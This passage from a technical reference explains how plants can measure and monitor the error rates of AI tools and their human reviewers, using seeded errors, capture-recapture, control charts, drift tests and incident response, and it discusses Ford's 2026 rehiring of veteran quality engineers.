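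### Two versions of the gate for maintenance instructions

The table compares a weak gate with a better one for the assistant's 300 monthly drafts on dangerous jobs.

| Part of the gate | Weak version | Better version | What should improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | The finished draft under a green "checks passed" banner | The job and the current manual, with the draft still hidden | Sensitivity |
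| Critical values | A box to tick: "values checked" | The reviewer enters the torque, isolation points and proof of zero pressure, then compares them with the draft | Sensitivity |
| Sources | A link to the page the assistant used | The current page beside each step, with a warning if the assistant used an older one | Sensitivity |
| Decision | One click to approve, written notes to reject | Measurements to approve, one click and a short reason to reject | Criterion |
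| Second reviewer | A supervisor who sees the first signature | For the most dangerous jobs, a technician who checks the draft independently against the equipment | Sensitivity |
| Workload | Six minutes a draft, with a target for clearing the queue | Twenty minutes a draft and no speed target | Both |
| After a rejection | The planner can release the draft anyway | The crew uses an approved older procedure or waits | Criterion |

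The better review step takes about 100 hours of reviewing a month instead of 30, plus the technicians' time. With 21 working days in a month, there are roughly 14 drafts to review each day. Two engineers could split them, each doing two sessions of about 70 minutes a day, and still have time for other work.

The weak gate would let the outdated torque in record 0417 through again. At the better gate, the reviewer first opens revision D and enters the torque listed there, 210. The software then shows her the draft and highlights the difference. She rejects the draft and reports the outdated index. The crew waits for a corrected procedure instead of using the older approved one, which might also contain the old torque.

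The technician might not learn from the manual alone that this crew greases its bolts. He can catch that problem if he has to record on his form which lubricant the crew uses, instead of whether the procedure "looks correct".

Reviewers may also bypass the better gate, for example by copying yesterday's values for a similar pump. Those entries would look complete, so the plant needs to test the gate with drafts containing errors it already knows about.

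## Measuring how many errors get past the reviewers

A validation gate can fail without anyone noticing, because the log still shows a decision on every draft even if the reviewer has stopped reading. Plants test their relief valves at intervals for a similar reason, because a valve stuck shut looks like a working one until the pressure rises.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for deciding how much evidence a drug company needs before it relies on an AI agent. It treats human review as a control that the company has to test. The company first grades the agent's risk without counting human review as a safeguard, and then tests whether the review works. Part of that test is checking whether reviewers can see the error. Someone who reads only the final recommendation may reject it if it is implausible, but can't notice that the agent skipped a document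 at the start.

The VITAL framework concerns drug development and clinical trials. Burugupalli and colleagues based it on 113 publications and other documents, a comparison of existing rules and standards, and interviews with 18 specialists. Only 5 of the 113 sources dealt with approval gates and limits on what agents may do. The team then applied VITAL to four uses, two of them real systems at AstraZeneca, which funded the work. They don't report what share of errors reviewers caught, and they acknowledge that these applications don't show how well the framework performs. They argue for testing approval gates but provide no evidence that tested gates let fewer errors through. Their argument doesn't depend on anything specific to drugs, so it also applies to factories.

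The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives similar advice for decisions about people. Its *Human review* recommends a written test plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to mix drafts with known errors in with the real ones. Suppose a plant adds 40 faulty drafts and its reviewers catch 28, or 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in such a small sample, runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. With 160 faulty drafts and the same catch rate, it would run from about 62 to 77 per cent.

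Forty seeds are still enough to distinguish a fairly good gate from a poor one, if the plant sets the pass mark beforehand. If the plant requires reviewers to catch at least 24 of the 40, a gate with a true catch rate of 70 per cent would fail about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time.

The result applies to real errors only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of copying slips but only 30 per cent of errors of meaning would score 70 per cent if 32 of the 40 seeded errors were copying slips. That score would greatly overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches in real drafts if software has already removed the copying slips.

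Good seeded errors therefore come from mistakes that earlier reviewers missed, such as the outdated torque in record 0417. Mistakes that reviewers caught are less useful, because people are already known to catch them. Each seeded error should also pass the automated checks, since those checks would normally flag any error that failed them before the reviewer saw it.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If the plant added 40 seeded drafts in one month to the 875 that pass the automated checks, the share of faulty drafts would rise from 2.3 to 6.6 per cent, and the measured catch rate would probably be too high. Adding ten a month would raise the share only to 3.4 per cent, but the plant would need four months to collect 40 results.

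A draft seeded with a deliberate error must never reach a technician. The software should block its release whatever the reviewer decides, and then tell the reviewer it was a test.

### What airports have learned from projected threats

Airport security has probably used seeding the longest. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system shows a message that it was a test, and she examines the X-ray image again with the picture removed. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the FAA's plan to bring the technique to passenger checkpoints.

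The FAA was already using test images on machines that scan bags for explosives, but a US audit, *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), found too little guidance on the settings and no controls over the restricted passwords. Anyone who can change how often test images appear can also make them predictable. In a plant, neither the reviewers nor the managers whose results depend on them should be able to see or change the schedule for seeding test errors.

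The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the scores to manage individual screeners. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), local directors must check the scores monthly and send anyone below a target to remedial training. The GAO also found that airports had not submitted all their results to the national database, which limited what the TSA could learn from them.

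#### How many tests a fair score needs

A month may be too short to judge one person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

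*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. On average, the airport needed 125 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone. The number of images needed rose over the four years as screeners caught more of them and their scores became harder to tell apart.

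These screeners saw an average of about 58 projected threats a month. By the same formula, about half of the variation in their monthly scores would be due to chance. If American screeners see a similar number, the TSA's monthly rule sends some people to training because they were unlucky.

A plant with ten seeds a month has far less data. If four reviewers share the seeds equally, each will take more than four years to see 125. The figure for drafts may differ from the figure for bags, but the plant can judge the gate as a whole long before it can judge any one reviewer.

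#### Do people just learn to spot the fakes?

A common objection to seeding is that people learn to recognise artificial errors instead of real ones. Buser and colleagues could test this because the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, screeners caught 79 per cent of the items. Screeners with higher scores on projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so the scores overstate how many real items they catch.

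Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, looked for the reason. They had 83 screeners search 600 projected images that other screeners had already rated for how artificial they looked. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the items around it, for instance tilted in a tray where a laptop and belt lay straight. This made the threat easier to find. Without such images, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7.

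Easy bags affected the detection rate much more than visible fakes did. When the researchers left out images of bags with little in them, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A smuggler would presumably choose a fuller bag. These estimates come from a statistical model of existing images, not from an experiment that varied one feature at a time, but they suggest that an airport should worry more about easy tests than about visible fakes.

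Reviewers in a plant may recognise seeds more easily. If one engineer writes all the seeds, reviewers may learn that he often swaps two valve numbers. The plant can ask reviewers after each decision whether they suspected a test. If they can tell seeds from real drafts, the plant should discard the result and write new seeds.

### Two reviewers and the errors they share

A plant can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Two reviewers read the same drafts separately, and someone compares their findings. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 25, and 15 errors are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors. If her 25 are half, there are 50 in total:

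total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors found by both = (30 × 25) / 15 = 50

Together the two reviewers found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different errors, so they missed about 10. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers adopted it to decide whether a document needs another inspection, as El Emam and Laitenberger explain in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001).

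The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the drafts contain 20 more errors, all copied from outdated manual pages, and both reviewers check the drafts against those same pages. Neither finds any of the 20, so the counts stay at 30, 25 and 15 and the estimate stays at 50. In reality there are 70 errors, and the reviewers have missed 30 of them instead of 10. The estimate is also too low, though less severely, when some errors are harder for both reviewers to see.

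The estimate can also be too high. If A checks drafts against the manual and B checks them against the equipment, their lists will overlap less. With only 5 errors in common, the formula gives a total of 150. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they usually appear on only one list. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before counting it.

In tests on software documents, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range instead of a single figure. In the example, the range is roughly 40 to 60 errors even if the reviewers are independent, so they may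 have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

The method also takes a lot of time. If 20 drafts a month are faulty and each contains one error, it takes two and a half months to collect 50 errors. Reading all the drafts from that period a second time, at six minutes each, would take about 220 hours. The method makes more sense for a single important batch, such as the procedures for a plant shutdown, than as a monthly measurement.

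### Re-examining approved drafts

Seeded errors and paired reviewers both measure how well people find errors. A plant may care more about how many errors remain in the drafts it has already approved. To estimate this, it can draw a random sample of approved drafts and have someone establish the right answer for each one by consulting the current manual and inspecting the equipment.

If a share *p* of approved drafts is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 per cent, the plant needs a clean sample large enough that it would occur at most 5 per cent of the time if *p* were 1 per cent:

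0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The plant must therefore examine 299 drafts and find no error. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 100 hours.

A gate can meet the target and still fail this test. If 6 of the 861 drafts approved in a typical month are wrong (0.7 per cent), a sample of 299 drawn over many months has only about a 12 per cent chance of containing no errors. One error in the sample doesn't prove that the gate misses its target, but it is consistent with an escape rate of up to about 1.6 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, the plant would have needed a sample of 473 drafts with only one error.

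The calculation assumes that the re-examiner finds every error in the sample. If she finds only 70 per cent, the plant needs 427 clean drafts instead of 299. If she checks drafts against the same outdated page as the reviewer, even thousands of clean drafts provide no evidence about errors that the page would hide from both of them.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that the reviewers are paying attention. If the assistant makes very few errors, the sample will probably be clean even if the reviewers approve everything unread. The plant still needs seeded errors to test whether they are checking the work.

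### Attribute agreement analysis

Factories already use attribute agreement analysis to test inspectors who sort parts into good and bad. Several inspectors judge the same parts, whose true condition the plant knows, and judge them again later in a different order. The plant then checks whether each inspector's judgments match across the two rounds, agree with the other inspectors' judgments, and are correct.

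The same procedure works for drafts. In this invented example, two reviewers each judge 50 drafts twice.

| Reviewer | Right both times | Changed her decision | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 38 | 10 | 2 |

The reviewers have similar scores but different problems. C is consistent but often wrong, perhaps because nobody told her that a complete isolation includes a pressure check. She needs a clearer definition of the term. D usually knows the right answer but wavers, so she may need more time or a better screen. If the plant had compared the reviewers only with each other, two people with C's misunderstanding would have agreed almost perfectly.

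The set should contain enough faulty drafts to show which kinds of error each reviewer misses. The plant should wait a few weeks between rounds, because a reviewer remembers an unusual procedure better than one of 50 similar bolts.

Reviewers know they are taking a test, and errors are much more common in the test set than in daily work, so their catch rate is likely to be higher than at the gate. The method is most useful for training and for agreeing on what counts as an error before the plant starts seeding.

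### From a catch rate to escaped errors

Of the 20 faulty drafts that reach the reviewers each month, the number that escape depends on the catch rate as follows.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 16 | 4 |
| 70% | 14 | 6 |
| 55% | 11 | 9 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 |

The first three rows cover the range consistent with the 40-seed test, so the plant still can't tell whether 4 or 9 faulty drafts reach the workshop each month.

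A real plant also doesn't know that 20 drafts are wrong. It knows how many real errors its reviewers caught, say 14, once someone has confirmed them. With a catch rate *c*, the number that escaped is

14 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If reviewers catch 14 errors in a month and their catch rate, *c*, is 70 per cent, then 6 errors escape. If *c* is 40 per cent, 21 escape, because the 14 caught are then part of a total of 35. Many errors may therefore escape even in a month when reviewers catch many, and the plant can't tell without an estimate of *c*.

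### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

The automated checks miss 20 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 40 per cent. If the reviewers miss 30 per cent, it is tempting to multiply: 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 escaped errors. This is correct only if the 30 per cent refers to the errors that the software missed. In general,

share that escapes = share the software misses × share of those that the reviewers also miss

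If the plant measured its reviewers' catch rate before it installed the software, they may catch only 40 per cent of the harder errors that remain, instead of 70 per cent. Then 12 errors escape each month, twice as many as calculated from the 70 per cent rate.

Adding another reviewer raises the same problem. For example, two reviewers might each miss 6 of the 20 errors that pass the software.

| How their misses overlap | Errors that escape both |
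|---|---|
| They miss errors independently | about 2 |
| Neither can detect 4 of the errors; they miss others independently | about 4 |
| They miss exactly the same errors | 6 |

In the last case, the plant pays for a second reading and gains nothing. Each reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors in every row, so the plant can't find out which row it is in by testing them separately.

The plant can measure how many errors get through by testing all the checks together rather than one at a time. It plants known errors, or seeds, before the automated checks, in the same mix as the assistant's own errors, and counts how many pass every check. If the software stops 60 of 100 seeds and the reviewers stop 16 of the other 40, then 24 get through. At that rate, about 12 of the assistant's 50 faulty drafts a month would get through.

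## Tracking errors over time, responding to them and retraining

A test with seeded errors measures how well the checks work only during the weeks it runs. The tool, the plant and the reviewers keep changing after that, and repeating a full test every week would take too much work. A plant can instead track figures it already collects, such as the number of drafts that its software and reviewers flag as wrong.

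### A control chart for errors found

That number goes up and down by chance even when nothing has changed. Factories have long used control charts to tell this variation from real changes. A control chart plots one figure per period against two limits that chance alone rarely crosses.

In the plant with 1,000 drafts a month, software catches 30 faulty drafts and reviewers catch another 14. Together they normally find 4.4 per cent of drafts wrong, or about 11 of the 250 in a week, not counting false alarms. If *p* is the normal share and *n* the number of drafts, the usual limits are

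*p* ± 3 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.044 ± 3 √(0.044 × 0.956 / 250) ≈ 0.044 ± 0.039

The upper limit is about 8.3 per cent, so the plant investigates when 21 or more of the 250 drafts are wrong. Chance alone produces that many wrong drafts in a week about once in five years.

Limits this wide make the chart slow to show a moderate change. Suppose an update to the model raises the number of faulty drafts by half, from 50 to 75 a month. The share found wrong rises to 6.6 per cent, but the chance of finding 21 in any one week, enough to trigger the alarm, is only about 15 per cent. The alarm comes after six and a half weeks on average, and the first month has an even chance of passing without one. Until then, 9 faulty drafts go undetected each month instead of 6.

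### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds moderate changes sooner because it carries each week's excess over to the next. The plant chooses a reference value about halfway between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 14, which lies between 11 and 16.5. If *x*ᵢ is the number of errors found in week *i*, the running sum is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − 14)

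In an ordinary week the count is below 14 and the sum stays at or near zero. The plant investigates when it reaches 9.

| Week | Errors found | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 18 | 10: investigate |

None of these weeks would have triggered the first chart. With these settings, the CUSUM detects a rise to 6.6 per cent after about four weeks on average, compared with six and a half for the first chart, and gives slightly fewer false alarms. Using both makes sense because the first chart is easier to read and still shows a sudden, severe failure in the week it happens.

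### When fewer errors turn up

A fall in the number of errors found may mean that the AI tool is making fewer errors, or that tired reviewers are missing more of them. In this example, both explanations lead to the same total of 37 errors found in 1,000 drafts.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Normal | Better tool | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| Found by software | 30 | 25 | 30 |
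| Found by reviewers | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Found in total | 44 | 37 | 37 |
| Escaped | 6 | 5 | 13 |

A chart of the total can't distinguish the two cases, and it would rarely trigger an alarm even if the reviewers stopped reading. The software would still find 7 or 8 errors a week, and the lower limit is about 0.5 per cent, so an alarm would require a week in which it found at most one. That would happen in fewer than one week in 200, although 20 faulty drafts would go undetected every month.

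The plant should therefore chart the errors found by the software separately from those found by the reviewers. The reviewers normally find three or four errors a week. When nothing is wrong, the chance that they find none in a week is about 3 per cent, but the chance of two such weeks in a row is less than 0.1 per cent. If the reviewers start finding fewer errors while the software finds as many as before, the plant can use seeded errors to test whether the reviewers' catch rate has fallen.

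A rising error count is just as ambiguous, because a new automated check or a recently trained reviewer will find more errors in drafts that are no worse than before. The plant should therefore mark new checks and reviewer training on the chart.

### Comparing inputs

Charting a tool's errors requires someone to find them first. A plant can also compare the tool's recent inputs with those from a period when it worked well, which it can do without knowing the correct outputs.

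For inputs that fall into categories, one common measure is the population stability index. If *a*ₖ is the current share of category *k* and *b*ₖ its earlier share, the index is

Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ) ln(*a*ₖ / *b*ₖ)

An assistant's requests might shift from 50 per cent lubrication, 30 per cent mechanical repair and 20 per cent electrical work to 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The population stability index for this change is about 0.06, and by a common rule of thumb anything under 0.1 is unimportant. But if the assistant gets 3 per cent of lubrication drafts wrong, 5 per cent of mechanical ones and 10 per cent of electrical ones, its overall error rate would rise from 5.0 to 5.7 per cent. The extra errors would all be in electrical work, where they are most likely to kill someone. A plant should set its own thresholds according to the harm an error could do.

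For measurements such as vibration, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60 per cent of last year's readings were below 2 millimetres per second and only 50 per cent of this month's are, the gap at that point is 0.10. With *n* independent readings in each period, the test reports a difference at the usual 5 per cent level when the gap exceeds about

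1.36 √(2 / *n*)

The test reports any difference above 0.06 for 1,000 readings, but above only 0.002 for a million. Sensors easily produce a million readings, so the test will report differences that have no practical importance. Readings taken a second apart are also far from independent, which makes false alarms even more common. It is better to compare a moderate number of readings spaced well apart, and to decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

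None of these tests can detect concept drift, because the inputs may have the same distribution as before.

Rao and colleagues list drift detection as an unsolved problem in monitoring and the best interval between checks as an open question. The 2025 and 2026 studies described at the start of this reference show that factory images and rented models change, but not how fast a tool in one plant becomes less accurate over a year, so a plant has to measure that itself.

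### Rerunning the reference set

A reference set detects changes in the tool directly, because the questions stay the same. The plant should rerun it after every change to the model, the prompt or the documents, and at regular intervals in case the supplier has changed something without notice.

The total score can hide important changes. Suppose an assistant answers 92 of 100 reference questions correctly before a change to its prompt and 90 afterwards. It could now be failing 9 questions it used to get right and answering 7 correctly that it used to fail. Some of those differences may be due to randomness in the model, so the plant should run each question several times. But if one of the 9 new failures is a missing lock-out step that recurs in every run, the new prompt is unacceptable whatever the total.

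Changes to documents are easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. If the reference set had contained a question about the flange bolts on pump P-204, rerunning it when the new manual came out would have revealed the outdated index three months before record 0417. This works only if someone updates the expected answer. Otherwise the test would mark answers based on the old manual as correct and answers based on the new one as wrong.

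If people tune the prompt until it passes every test question, it will eventually suit those questions better than real requests. The plant can reduce this problem by hiding some of the questions from them and adding new ones from recent work.

### The response, in order

Once a chart, a failed reference question or a broken machine reveals a problem, the first steps should limit the harm. Finding the cause can wait until then. For the broken bolts on P-204, the response would go roughly like this:

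1. Stop the tool or fall back. The shift leader suspends the assistant for every job that depends on values from a manual. Crews use approved procedures written without it, after someone has compared their torques with the current manuals.
2. Find the affected outputs. The engineer searches the log for all drafts since the index went out of date, not just those for this pump. Of about 10,000 drafts, suppose 400 cite a superseded page and 30 contain a value that has since changed.
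3. Correct them. If 12 of the 30 jobs have not started, the planner withdraws those instructions, including printed copies. Crews revisit the other 18, starting with the joints that could injure someone if they failed.
4. Find the cause. Nobody was responsible for updating the index when a manual changed, and no check covered revision numbers. These are separate faults, and updating the index repairs only one of them.
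5. Test the fix. The engineer repeats the request from record 0417, which should now produce 210 N·m. She also runs the old draft through the new revision check, which should stop it, and then reruns the whole reference set to see whether anything else has changed.
6. Release it under change control. Someone other than the engineer approves the change, and the plant records what changed and how to reverse it. The assistant returns to a few kinds of job first.

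The person on shift needs the authority to take the first step alone, including at night. When nobody knows how far the problem extends, suspending the whole assistant is safer than suspending part of it. But a fallback has limited capacity. If writing a procedure by hand takes 45 minutes, the 300 monthly drafts for dangerous jobs would take 225 hours. A plant without that much engineering time has to decide beforehand which jobs it would postpone.

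After a bad update to a rented model, the quickest remedy is to return to the previous version, but the supplier may no longer offer it.

Saving the evidence before anyone repairs anything also matters, because once the plant has rebuilt the index, the engineer can reproduce the error only if she kept a copy. After the release, the old centre line on the control chart may no longer apply, and the plant needs several weeks of new data to calculate another.

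Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring and complained that organisations share too little information about incidents. Most plants therefore have to learn from their own incidents.

### The hazards of retraining on corrections

When a tool gets worse, an obvious remedy is to retrain it on the reviewers' corrections, but these are a biased sample of its mistakes. They are convenient to use because they are already in the log, and each one shows a mistake along with a better answer.

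The inspector checks only the parts the defect camera rejects. Retraining the camera on her labels can teach it to stop rejecting sound parts, but gives it no examples of the defects it missed. It may even become more lenient and miss more of them. The result is worse if the plant adds the passed parts to the training data as "sound", because the 7 defective parts the camera misses each hour, or 56 in an eight-hour shift, then teach it to pass parts like them.

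Retraining can also reinforce errors that reviewers missed. Of the 50 faulty drafts each month, 6 get past both the software and the reviewers and enter the log as approved. An assistant retrained on a year of approved drafts will learn from 72 dangerous examples. It may then repeat those errors more consistently, and checks for disagreement between its answers would miss them too.

The same labels make the retrained tool look better than it is. If the plant measures accuracy by how often reviewers accept a draft, every error they overlook counts as a success. Measured accuracy therefore rises as reviewers become more trusting, even if the tool hasn't changed. Rao and colleagues list capturing such feedback loops between people and AI as an open problem in monitoring.

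Frequent retraining can also teach a tool to treat a worsening machine as normal. For example, a plant might retrain a detector every month to raise an alarm when vibration is 20 per cent above the previous month's average. If vibration grows by 2 per cent a month, the detector never raises an alarm, although after two years the machine vibrates 61 per cent more than at the start. The plant should keep a fixed baseline from when the machine was in good condition and compare new readings with it.

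The plant can reduce the other hazards by labelling some outputs chosen at random, whether or not the tool flagged them, and by having people judge them before they see the tool's answer. At the camera line, random checks of passed parts find one missed defect every ten hours, so collecting 100 missed defects would take 1,000 hours. The plant will therefore want to check more of the doubtful parts. This is sound as long as it records each part's chance of being selected and weights the labels accordingly. A part with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten parts, and a part that was certain to be selected counts as one.

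A retrained tool also has to pass a test on ground truth that was not used in its training. For a car engine, one way to get ground truth is to take the engine apart.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford takes apart a finished engine every day at its Essex engine plant in Canada. The company has also become the best-known example of a manufacturer relying too much on automated quality control, though its statements about AI were narrower than many headlines suggest.

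According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford executives spoke to reporters about the company's quality problems on 24 June 2026. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, which seems to carry the same Bloomberg report, quotes Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, as saying that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. In the same article, Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. He added that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers and that its AI tools needed training by the most experienced people.

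According to the same report, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. They train younger staff and run mandatory meetings to find the causes of quality problems, and they have reprogrammed AI tools.

Ford's statements differ on how many veterans it added and whether it hired them all. In its own account of 25 June, Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300. They have no daily production duties and act as internal auditors, holding weekly design reviews to find possible failures before production starts. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a company statement that Ford had hired more than 350 experienced specialists. On 2 July, Rosenholtz updated his article, *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, with a statement from Ford that it had added more than 350 "through internal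 promotions or new talent".

Some of the specialists may never have left Ford, and the published figures don't show how many returned, how many were new and how many were promoted. The claim that "Ford rehired 350 engineers" is therefore almost certainly wrong if it means that all 350 had left and come back.

Ford also still uses AI inspection. Rogelberg describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. It alerts the operator, who can correct a fault before the part moves on. Ford says the system runs in 33 plants, uses more than 1,000 cameras and has carried out millions of inspections. The company says AI is a powerful tool for catching possible quality problems but is only as good as the people using it.

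### What reports inferred

Several articles claimed more than the executives' published quotations support. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* claims that 900 AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. The quotations don't establish this, though it may be true. Galhotra spoke of automated quality systems in general, and Poon's remark about design requirements seems to concern engineering work before production, which involves no camera inspection.

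The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Ford believed AI could replace experienced workers. Poon admitted to neglecting their experience, which is a different mistake, though Ford could have made both. Rosenholtz infers that Ford brought people back temporarily to train their own replacements. In its statement, Ford says they are working alongside newer staff and teaching the next generation, but doesn't say how long they will stay.

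The disagreement is visible in an OECD database that uses software to collect and label news about AI incidents. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI, and this led to 94 recalls and safety incidents. Of the eleven articles listed on the page, the software labelled seven as describing an AI incident, meaning that AI had caused harm, and four as background information without such harm. Two of the articles appear to be the same Bloomberg report under different headlines, but the software labelled them differently. The OECD states that the database doesn't represent its official views. Anyone who counts industrial AI failures from such a database should read the underlying reports first.

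### Why the case does not isolate AI as the cause

Ford's quality was poor while it used AI tools, and it improved after experienced engineers joined. But many other things changed as well. According to Ford, the company has since 2023:

- put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one organisation;
- replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in that organisation;
- involved suppliers earlier in design, which it credits with 30 per cent fewer problems at launch in a year;
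- run hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios on its software.

It also added more AI vision systems in its factories. No published comparison shows how similar plants or models did with the engineers but without the other changes, or what share of defects the AI tools caught before and after.

The main evidence of improvement is a survey by the market research company J.D. Power, which counts the problems buyers report in the first three months of ownership. Ford rose from tenth place among mainstream brands to first in a year, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles. That is a large gain, but quality improved across the whole industry (JD Power, 2026), so Ford's own changes probably account for only part of it. Ford improved most in infotainment (screens and phone connections), which it attributes to better software. Veterans looking for weak mechanical parts seem unlikely to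 have achieved most of that improvement.

A three-month survey also provides little information about parts that wear out after years. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America in June 2026 and expected to spend about a billion dollars on warranty and materials that year. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair, since a car recalled today may contain a design that is several years old. Because of this delay, the 2026 recall figures can't show whether the engineers' reviews work.

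The case is good evidence that a large manufacturer found its automated systems insufficient and decided to add experienced people. It can't show how much of the earlier trouble came from AI or how many defects the engineers now prevent.

### Engine teardowns as ground truth

The best first-hand account of the teardowns is *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), an interview with Poon by a member of Ford's communications department. Poon explains that a company that tests an engine only every three months lets many engines go by between tests. If a teardown reveals a fault, Ford holds the shipment until the fault has been dealt with. Engineers also analyse the oil for traces of metal and other materials, which can reveal that a bearing or gear is wearing too fast even though the engine runs perfectly on the test stand.

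Physical tests produce hundreds of complicated measurement curves a day. AI software learns what a normal curve looks like and flags unusual ones, which Poon says people find very hard to spot. A teardown can then show whether the unusual curve came from a real fault, so the plant gets a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI's output.

Daily teardowns find faults much sooner than quarterly ones. If one engine in ten has a fault that a teardown always reveals, taking apart one random engine a day finds the fault after ten days on average, compared with two and a half years at one engine every three months. Rare faults are still hard to find this way. If one engine in 1,000 is faulty, 90 daily teardowns have only about a 9 per cent chance of including a faulty engine.

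Ford apparently uses AI to help decide which engine to take apart, according to IBTimes' *Ford Launches Daily Engine Teardown Programs at All Plants to Improve Quality*, which relays a *Road & Track* interview with Essex plant manager Neil Wilson. TopGir's *Ford destroys one new engine every day*, which summarizes the same interview, reports that the software looks for engines whose components may be outside their tolerances and marks them yellow or red.

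This should find more faults per teardown, as long as the software picks out faulty engines better than chance. But the share of faulty engines in such a sample is a poor guide to the share among all engines, and engines with a fault that the software can't recognise may never be torn down. Retraining the software on these results would repeat the problem of the defect camera that learns only from its own rejects. A plant that can do two teardowns a day should let the software choose one engine and draw the other at random.

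According to IBTimes, Wilson said the daily teardowns had already helped reduce warranty claims and recalls. He manages the programme, and the other changes at Ford happened at the same time, so his claim should be checked against independent data.

Teardowns can identify the broken part after a failure, as they did in the case of Ford's 2026 recall of faulty pistons. According to Ford's chronology, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, an Explorer's engine failed its end-of-line test in Chicago on 18 March, and a teardown showed that the top of one piston had broken. Six days later the problem went to an internal review group. On 27 March five Bronco Sports failed the same kind of test at a plant in Mexico, and teardowns found the same damage. Ford's engineers then worked with the piston supplier to find the cause.

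The tests and teardowns revealed the fault quickly, but the recall still had to cover vehicles that had passed. In *Five Ford Models Are Being Recalled For The Same EcoBoost Engine Problem*, Carter (2026) reports that what appears to be the same recall covered 4,802 vehicles with the 2.3-litre engine and 5,199 Bronco Sports. Besides stopping the line when a fault is found, the company therefore has to trace what it has already released, as with the maintenance drafts.

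### Company practices in the World Economic Forum's playbook

The World Economic Forum's *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026), a playbook for companies introducing AI in factories, presents more favourable examples. The Forum drew on over 40 consultations, visits to factories and at least ten workshops, according to its *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026). Its *Case studies* page states that the Forum developed the examples with the organisations concerned, so the results are best treated as self-reported. A column in Business Standard describes two of the examples.

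ACG, a pharmaceutical company based in Mumbai, runs equipment more than sixty years old and makes over 5,000 product variants. Operators used to set up the machines from experience, which led to inconsistent settings and lower yields. A model trained on more than two years of records now recommends the initial settings. Operators enter them and refine the model based on what the machines produce.

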